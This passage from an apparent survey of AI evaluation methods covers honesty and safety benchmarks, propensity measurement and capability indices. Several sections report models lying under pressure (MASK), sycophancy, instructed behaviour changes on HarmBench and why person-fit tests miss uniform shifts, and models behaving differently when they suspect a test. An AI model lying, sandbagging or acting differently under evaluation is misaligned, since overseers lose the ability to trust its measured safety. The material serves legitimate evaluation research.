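Without assumptions about the reviewers, only judgments from outside the pool can establish how many acceptable papers they missed. If experts read a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers, they can estimate that number to within 50 with 95% confidence. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of AI reviewers. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 acceptable papers, and the total number missed would still be unknown.

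### What a small labelled sample adds

A few labels can greatly improve estimates of overall rates. In the study of repeated verdicts, revealing the true labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 0.12 to 0.03 where the acceptance gap was positive, and from 0.27 to 0.04 where it was not. In three settings with a gap of about 0.16, five to seven labelled items reduced the error from 0.29 to 0.03.

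The last figure is too good to expect in practice, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that their proportion of right responses nearly matched that of the full set, the very quantity being estimated. In a simple random sample of seven items from a set where half the responses were right, the sample proportion alone would be off by about 0.16 on average. Where the acceptance gap was 0.6 or more, the label-free estimate was already within about 0.03, and adding labels changed it little.

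Labels did not help to classify individual items. With a gap of about 0.16 and 5% of the items labelled, AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.52. The semi-supervised version used the labels to determine whether acceptance indicated a right response, and with so few labels it got the direction wrong in six of 15 fits. With half of the items labelled, AUC only returned to its original level. If a judge accepts right and wrong responses at nearly the same rate, you can't use labels for other items to tell whether a given response is right.

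Labels also help catch bad settings. Rozza and colleagues tested two versions of SkillAggregation with and without 250 labelled questions for choosing their settings. The basic version scored about the same either way (73.2% without the labels and 72.9% with them). The more flexible version scored 49.6% with its default settings and 73.2% with settings chosen using the labels.

### Questions that have no key

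All these tests use questions that somebody could already answer, and such questions tend to suit label-free methods. In the jury study, the right answer was the single most popular one on 61% of the questions, and at least one of the nine language models gave it on 94%. Weighting the models' votes cannot find a right answer that none of them gave. Both percentages could be much lower for open research problems or claims that experts dispute.

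One of the three VerifyBench prompts left out the reference answer, so the judges had to decide for themselves whether each response was right, as they would if no key existed. With this prompt, all seven judges accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones on the harder set. These were the seven settings in which the method ranked responses worse than chance, and the judges' verdicts alone could not have shown that the ranking was reversed.

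## Honesty and safety scores

Researchers have no answer key for honesty as they do for mathematics. Whether an AI model is honest depends on its beliefs, which, like its abilities, researchers cannot observe directly. Benchmarks of truthfulness or safety usually score something easier to observe, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a response contains a refusal. These scores may or may not track the model's disposition to be honest or safe.

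### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and refusal

Suppose a user asks an AI model in which year a bridge opened, and the true answer is 1998. The model's belief and its statement can each match the truth or not:

| Case | Belief | Statement | Accurate | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and right | 1998 | 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | 1995 | 1995 | No | No | Yes |
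| Ordinary lie | 1998 | 1995 | Yes | No | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | 1995 | 1998 | No | Yes | No |

Accuracy measures whether a model's belief matches the truth, truthfulness measures whether its statement matches the truth, and honesty measures whether its statement matches its belief. Most benchmarks record only the statement and the truth, so they can't show whether a false statement is an honest mistake or a lie. A model that refuses to answer makes no statement, so each benchmark needs a rule for scoring refusals.

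### Why a disposition need not behave like an ability

In an item response model, more ability never makes a pass less likely. Caution doesn't work this way, because an AI model with too little of it helps with dangerous requests and one with too much refuses harmless ones.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities. They give each item $j$ an ideal band, from $b_{lj}$ to $b_{uj}$, and multiply two logistic curves:

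$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta) = A_j\,\sigma\big(a'_j(\theta - b_{lj})\big)\,\sigma\big(a'_j(b_{uj} - \theta)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and $\theta$ is the AI model's propensity. The slope $a'_j$ is steeper for narrow bands, and $A_j$ sets the highest probability to 1.

One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. The ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the probability of choosing correctly is 1 for a model at −1, 0.54 for a model at 1 and 0.17 for a model at 2. If the band has no upper limit, the second curve drops out and the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic model.

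A model at −4 also passes the gambling item with probability 0.17. If AI models were spread evenly around −1, their risk aversion would largely determine their results but have zero correlation with them, so a linear factor model would miss it. Two items can also reward opposite ends of the same propensity. More caution always raises a model's score for refusing harmful requests and lowers its score for answering harmless ones, so the two scores may correlate negatively even though both are safety scores.

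### Measuring propensities by changing them

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate the limits of the bands for each item from a written rubric, rather than inferring them from a score matrix. The rubric is a detailed form of construct label. This method lets them measure one AI model without comparing it with others.

Researchers tested the method by instructing 12 AI models to show seven different levels of each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. Under these instructions, the models answered about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity. The instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only four of the 12 that involved introversion.

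Induced changes are good evidence because the researchers know what they changed. However, the instructions and the rubric describe the same scale, so the test shows that the estimates change with the instructions. It is weaker evidence that they measure how a model behaves by default.

The researchers also predicted results on six benchmarks not designed around a propensity. Adding propensity ratings to capability ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the training data, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 on new items from benchmarks in the training data. The added ratings describe the items, not the AI models' measured propensities, so the gain supports those measurements only indirectly. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), proposes a general set of propensities so that evaluators don't invent a new one for each problem and produce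 profiles that can't be compared.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) used a similar check for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. They studied personal and moral conversations, which often have no right answer. In three studies, 877 people read a conversation and rated the chatbot. Factor analysis led to an eight-item scale with three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three.

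The scale therefore responds to the disposition it is named after. But its factors come from differences between ratings of 16 conversations, so they describe how people perceive chatbots and may not match how AI models differ from one another. The excitement factor also has only two items, and people tended to view excitement favourably, so it may partly measure friendliness.

### Which safety scores follow general capability

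In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. Their title is a word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They took the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score. It accounted for 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety score, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer:

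| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the information given | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
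| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA was at least as closely related to capability as a typical capability benchmark. This is probably because TruthfulQA checks whether statements are true, so a model can score higher by knowing more, without becoming more honest.

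Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge measure capability, while benchmarks of propensities measure something else. They warn against relying on that distinction without data, and the sycophancy result shows why. Its correlation with capability was −0.67, which they describe as low, but this is as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, in the opposite direction. Among these models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic. The samples were also small. With 26 models, a 95% interval for the MACHIAVELLI correlation would run from roughly −0.75 to −0.1, even if the models were unrelated.

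A benchmark's scoring rule can determine whether its scores track capability. Suppose one AI model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.24 respectively. In the researchers' data, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at only 0.20.

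Some safety properties may improve as models become more capable, so a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because one that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Separating belief from assertion

A later paper by the same lead author, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), introduces a benchmark that measures belief separately. It defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. Each of the 1,500 examples has a factual proposition, a prompt that gives the AI model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact.

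The model answers the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, also answers two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. An AI judge determines which version of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie, but evasive responses and examples with no consistent belief do not. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie.

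Among ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The benchmark scores accuracy and honesty separately. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

The negative correlation is weaker evidence about scale than it seems, because this definition counts a response as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on half of the examples and a large one on 90%, and both contradict those beliefs 40% of the time. The small model lies on 20% of all examples and the large one on 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, even though they contradict their beliefs at the same rate. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' beliefs pass the consistency checks more often. Counting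 only examples with a consistent belief would remove this effect, but their correlation with compute uses the score over all examples.

Other checks support the benchmark. On 150 examples, scores based on human labels matched the automated scores 86% of the time. When GPT-4o was taken out of its role and asked about its earlier answer, its admissions matched the benchmark's verdicts in 84% of cases, excluding evasions. Models that placed more value on honest actions in a separate test also lied less.

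### What changes a MASK score

Later studies have tried to change honesty directly and measured the effect on MASK. *Activation steering* means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three versions with patterns meant to represent honesty, and these raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 54% to between 76% and 81%. If steering made the model more honest, this is the kind of evidence that Borsboom's causal standard of validity requires. But steering might instead have made the model less willing to play the role in the prompt, which would also raise the score.

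Role-play is a serious problem for MASK. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro responding to a MASK prompt as if writing fiction, including narration of the character's feelings. The benchmark would count this as a lie, although the model may not have meant to deceive. When the researchers asked AI models how believable the scenarios were, larger and newer models generally rated most of them unconvincing. If such models treat more of the prompts as fiction, their honesty scores will fall even if they are no more inclined to deceive.

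Recent scores also show that models can differ greatly in honesty. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) measures honesty as the share of honest responses, and gives 88% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and about 45% for Code World Model. That gap fits Ren and colleagues' view that developers' training choices strongly affect honesty. However, these figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones, which included credit for evasion.

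MASK scores have so far failed to predict deception in a different setting. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no significant relationship between the MASK scores of 12 models and how often they won a social game as the impostor. With 12 models, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. Winning also takes skill at deception, not just willingness to deceive, so a capable and mostly honest model could do well.

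### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for whatever dimensions lay behind existing safety scores, rather than starting from a definition of honesty as MASK does. They collected responses from 192 AI models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, and fitted a separate two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis with an oblimin rotation on the ability estimates of the 134 AI models that had valid scores on every item they kept.

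One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm:

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
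| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge trained for the task | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
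| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. A single propensity would produce this pattern if the first two benchmarks rewarded one end of it and OR-Bench-Hard rewarded the other. Averaging all three scores would therefore cancel out much of what they have in common. For example, 25 well-chosen items recovered the ranking by the plain average with a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. The average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed is a coherent measure of strictness, though a model that scores higher on it isn't necessarily safer or better.

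### Do the factor names fit?

The factor named "truthfulness" is based on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52. Only TruthfulQA is meant to test truthfulness, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusal. Two benchmarks are also too few to identify a factor that is unrelated to the others, and this one correlates at only 0.01 with refusal strictness.

The benchmarks don't seem to divide as neatly as the names suggest. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. If AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, they would be almost uncorrelated, because those factors correlate at only 0.01. At least one of the benchmarks must therefore also depend on another factor.

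The truthfulness factor could partly be general capability, because TruthfulQA scores closely tracked general capability in 2024. None of the eight benchmarks is an ordinary capability test, so the analysis can't rule this out. Individual TruthfulQA results are also unstable. When the researchers asked the same models the same questions again, the score changed on a median of 25% of items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. The factor isn't honesty in the sense of saying what one believes, because neither benchmark measures belief.

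"Contextual harm" is even more doubtful. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so the name doesn't describe it well. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a response. A model that refuses in unusual words could score badly on both. The factor might therefore reflect how models phrase refusals, which would fit Desai and colleagues' finding that a shared format predicted correlations better than a shared concept did.

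Fonseca Rivera and colleagues defend the distinction by pointing out that these two benchmarks don't share the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. This suggests they measure something other than strictness, but a difference in scoring could also weaken the trade-off. Rescoring AdvBench with the AI judge used for HarmBench would directly test whether scoring explains the difference. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, the third factor would probably be a product of the scoring method.

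The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of parallel analysis supports three factors and another supports only two. With eight benchmarks, a three-factor model has just seven degrees of freedom, so its high CFI is fairly weak evidence of good fit. Its RMSEA never reached the usual threshold for close fit.

The researchers also fitted multidimensional item response models directly to 5,055 items. The two-dimensional model had the best BIC. Predictions for held-out AI models improved by 14,718 units of log-likelihood with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The researchers conclude that at least two dimensions are well supported, and they use three descriptively. They say the factor names summarize the loadings and are not validated constructs.

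### The HELM Safety audit

Even refusing harmful requests may not be a single disposition. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a suite that reports one average score across five benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. But across 81 AI models, three of those four had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left little variation to analyse. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, could separate the models well.

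Differences near the ceiling can still contain some information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 77 AI models on Anthropic Red Team, one of the three saturated benchmarks. Sixty-seven models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and a score of 99.9% means one. The difference in results is real, but a gap of nearly five units of ability makes it look more precise than so few failures can justify.

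Stewart and colleagues then tested whether one dimension could explain the HarmBench results. They hid a fifth of the responses and measured how well each statistical model predicted them, using log-loss, for which lower is better:

| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 |
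| Seven abilities, by type of harm | 0.255 |

The 0.470 is not a fair benchmark for one dimension, because the two-parameter model fitted even the training data worse than the simpler Rasch model, so the algorithm must have missed the best solution. It is fairer to compare 0.322 with 0.258. On a typical hidden response, these values correspond to giving the actual result a probability of about 72% and 77%.

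The three types of request are direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Ability on the first two correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. Without the copyright items, separating the other two types improved log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Much of the evidence against a single dimension therefore comes from the copyright items, and refusing dangerous requests may be close to a single disposition.

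Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, almost exactly the number left after removing the copyright items, so memorisation probably had little effect on the refusal factor they found.

The audit also looked for items that favoured one developer. It compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores and found 13 items on which their pass rates differed by more than chance would explain. When the researchers matched models separately for each type of request, only one item remained. This suggests that the overall score mixed several kinds of behaviour. But the comparison involved only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching within each type can hide real differences between developers.

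### Detecting altered behaviour

All these analyses assume that an AI model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect when this is false. They instructed models to be unusually cautious on part or all of HarmBench, and call this sandbagging. The term usually means underperforming on purpose, but here the instructed models looked safer than they normally are.

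Their main tool is a person-fit statistic, which compares a model's pattern of passes and failures with the pattern expected at its estimated ability. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the responses, the statistic is

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)}},$$

and a very low value means that the pattern is surprising. Suppose an AI model has ability 0 and takes an easy item with difficulty −1 and a hard one with difficulty 1, both with discrimination 1.5. It passes only the easy one with probability 0.67, and only the hard one with probability 0.03. Both patterns give a score of 50%, but the second is 20 times less likely.

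The researchers set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of unaltered models. The test caught 90% of runs in which the change affected one category of harm and 97% of those in which a trigger switched the change on, but only 35% of those in which the change affected every item.

The low figure follows from the item response model. If an instruction adds the same amount $c$ to a model's caution on every item, the probability of a pass becomes

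$$P(Y_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta + c - b_j)}},$$

which is exactly the probability for an unaltered model with ability $\theta + c$. Nothing in the pattern can distinguish the two. A selective change doesn't have this effect, because it raises some responses and leaves the rest at their usual level.

The uniform change can be detected by comparing a model's new results with an earlier estimate of its ability. Using a new 40-item test, the researchers caught 84% of the uniform runs this way. Both tests together caught 94% to 97% of every kind of change, but their combined false alarm rate must be at least 10%.

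These rates come from about 30 runs of each kind, so the 90% could plausibly be from 75% to 97%. False alarms would also be a problem if alterations were rare. If one model in 100 were altered, a test that caught 90% of altered models and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would produce about 11 false alarms for every altered model it caught. Models that had learned in training to hide their behaviour might also be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

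### Models that suspect a test

The record of earlier behaviour helps only if the model was behaving normally when researchers recorded it. If a model is more cautious in every test than in normal use, its ability estimate will be equally inflated each time, and no shift will appear.

This is a practical concern because recent models sometimes write that they may be being tested. Honesty tests may be especially easy to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for such remarks in models' responses, uses MASK prompts as examples that look like tests and contrasts them with prompts from real conversations.

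A model that suspects it is being tested may become more cautious. If models do this, the effect on a score matrix depends on whether they all change by the same amount. An equal shift would leave the correlations between benchmarks roughly as they were, so a factor analysis would look normal even though every model seemed safer than it was. If some models changed more than others, the scores of those models would rise more on every benchmark that rewards caution. This could produce a strong "safety" factor that mainly measured how readily each model reacts to being tested. Comparing the scores with behaviour in ordinary use could reveal the problem, but adding more tests of the same kind would only strengthen the factor.

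## Whether recovered capabilities predict results outside the data

An estimated capability is more useful if it predicts results that the analyst did not use to estimate it. Some predictions are much harder than others, and success at an easy one is weak evidence about the rest:

| What the analyst predicts | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Missing scores in the same matrix | The statistical model describes these AI models and benchmarks well enough to fill gaps |
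| Scores on a new benchmark | The estimate captures something that the original benchmarks share with other tasks |
| Scores of stronger, later AI models | The relationship holds beyond the range of the data |
| Results in real work | The estimate matters for what people use AI to do |

Prediction can't settle what an estimate measures. Parameter count also predicts scores on new benchmarks, and it isn't an ability.

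### Short and adaptive tests

The easiest task is to predict an AI model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. If the model gets 70 of 100 randomly chosen questions right, the standard error of that score is about 4.6 percentage points. An item response model can predict the full score more accurately. The analyst estimates the AI model's ability from its 100 answers, calculates its probability of passing every question in the benchmark, and averages those probabilities.

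*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) used this approach to estimate scores on MMLU, an academic test with about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected questions, with a typical error of about 2 points. *metabench* (Kipnis et al., 2024) cut six benchmarks to under 3% of their combined length and still recovered total scores to within about a point.

A short fixed test has to compromise on difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate AI models well only within a narrow range of ability, while a wide spread of difficulties leaves few questions at each level. An adaptive test mostly avoids this compromise by choosing each question based on the answers so far, so a strong model soon gets only hard questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models and got less variable results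 on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions.

These efficiency gains barely change construct validity. Suppose a benchmark correlates at only 0.30 with the ability it is meant to measure, and a short version correlates at 0.99 with the full one. The short version's correlation with the ability must be between 0.16 and 0.43. If BBQ scores mostly reflect careful reading, a short version that reproduces them will too.

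Short tests also use question difficulties and discriminations estimated from older AI models' scores. If a new model saw some of the questions in training, the estimates for those questions are wrong for it, and a 50-question test has few other questions to offset the error.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles a larger version of the missing-score problem, in which most AI models have never taken most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Their formula is the two-parameter logistic model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

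$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the AI model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model was tested only on a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model was tested on both and scored 90% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 8 points below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are about 30 points apart. Because the old and new models each scored 50%, they are also about 30 points apart.

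The link depends on the third model being typical. If its developer had trained it specifically for the hard benchmark and it scored 50% there, the gap would shrink to 22 points, and the new model's estimate would fall by 8 points even though its own results had not changed. With many shared models, such distortions partly cancel out, unless several developers train for the same benchmark.

As in a factor model, the data don't determine the scale, and here they don't determine its zero point either. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, makes the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then rescales everything so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

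Benchmark slopes differ a great deal. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. An AI model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty better, but is less informative about models far above or below it.

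The current index covers 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 for each AI model. It uses a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible capabilities for each one. One reason for switching to this method was that its uncertainty estimates are better justified, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

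The new method can't accept a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. The formula suggests why, since with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one of 99% puts it only 22 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the strongest models have the most near-perfect scores.

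### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues compared the scores given by the formula with the actual scores. The average $R^2$, the share of variation that the formula explains, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Because these scores had helped to fit the index, both figures measure how well the formula fits existing data rather than how well it predicts new scores.

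Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. They also think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models have scored well on them yet.

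The index is fairly stable when the data change. Ho and colleagues published capability estimates for 17 AI models on their original scale. Converting these to the current scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as fixed points, puts the other 15 within 2.5 points of their values in Epoch AI's later table, which runs to the summer of 2026. This is good evidence that the index is reliable, although the two fits share many scores.

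ECI also agrees closely with other indices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between ECI and its own capability measure across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, replaced ECI with an index from the company Artificial Analysis for the 55% of papers where it could, and two main results kept the same direction. However, all these indices summarise benchmark scores, so they could agree and still miss the same things.

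### Observational scaling laws

Predicting a new benchmark is harder, because the analyst has to show that old scores carry over to a different task. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made an influential early attempt. An ordinary scaling law relates training compute to performance within one family of AI models. Theirs goes through a short list of capabilities that all families share:

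$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta' S_m + \alpha, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

$E_m$ is model $m$'s error rate on the task of interest, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the logit transformation. $S_m$ is the list of capabilities, $\beta$ holds their weights for this task, and $C_m$ is now training compute, not capability. $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability. Only these two values differ between families, so an analyst can fit the first equation to models from all families at once.

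Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities with principal component analysis. Their data were the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the three as general, reasoning and programming capability.

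Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. But many families have only three to five model sizes, and with three points, unrelated quantities would exceed 0.9 about a fifth of the time. The consistency across families is therefore stronger evidence than any single fit.

The equations can also be used to compare models in units of compute. Suppose that $\beta'S_m + \alpha$, written in terms of accuracy instead of error, rises by 1.0 for each tenfold increase in compute within the Llama-2 family. If a model from another family is 0.5 above a Llama-2 model, it matches what Llama-2 would reach with about 3.2 times that Llama-2 model's compute, regardless of how much compute the other family's model used.

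### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, then predicting the performance of the other 30. They chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had seen performance jump with scale: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit by three quarters and removing GSM8K from the capability benchmarks.

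The predictions were much closer than those from training compute alone, and performance followed a smooth curve instead of a jump. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024. When they checked the equations that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they still extrapolated well. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary holdout, because Ruan and colleagues couldn't have adjusted their choices to suit models that did not yet exist.

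They also predicted scores on two benchmarks of AI agents, but the holdouts were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. Programming scores had a large weight in both predictions, which is plausible for tasks that involve giving commands to a computer.

The law also predicted that stronger models would gain more from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, than from sampling several such answers and taking a vote. Twelve well-chosen models were enough to recover the trends found with all 47, so a laboratory with little money could repeat the analysis.

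Extrapolation here means predicting some of an existing model's scores from its other scores. To predict a new model's score on Persian questions, the analyst needs that model's scores on the eight common benchmarks. Forecasting an unbuilt model's scores would require the second equation, with values of $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for a family that may not exist yet.

Kearns objects that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, but in the comparison described earlier, the components predicted missing subtasks far better than size alone did. Tests such as HellaSwag and GSM8K are also now so easy that they no longer distinguish between the strongest models. An analyst could apply the same equations to harder benchmarks but would have to refit them.

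### Forecasts against the models of 2025 and 2026

A simpler kind of forecast extends the trend in the best ECI score to date. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about 13 points a year on the current scale (interval 11 to 16).

That forecast was close to the scores of later releases for ten months, then too low. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the trend predicts about 161 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was released and scored 162.5. For mid-November 2026 it predicts about 166, or 170 at the upper end of the interval, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also put Claude Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

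A forecast made in April 2024 would have failed sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress was about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 afterwards. Extending the slower rate from GPT-4 Turbo's score that April would have given an expected best score of about 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which no one could have anticipated from past scores.

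Neither the success nor the failure is strong evidence about the latent variable. A straight trend could continue in either the "deep" or the "contingent" world. Forecasts for single benchmarks would be a stronger test of ECI, since they depend on the difficulties and slopes as well as the trend.

### Putting people and AI models on one scale

All these predictions assume that an item works the same way for the new AI models as for the old ones. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. For an item $j$ and any group $g$ of test-takers, it requires

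$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta, g) = P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta).$$

Test-takers with equal ability must have the same chance of passing, whichever group they belong to.

The weakest form of invariance in a factor model requires only that the same benchmarks load on the same factors in both groups. If the loadings are also equal, an analyst can compare how strongly the factors relate to other variables in each group. Comparing the groups' average abilities also requires equal intercepts, where an intercept is the expected score of a test-taker at zero on every factor. Suppose people and AI models with the same reasoning ability average 80% and 50% on a test because it uses pictures that the models read badly. The loadings could be equal, but the 30-point difference would come from reading the pictures rather than from reasoning.

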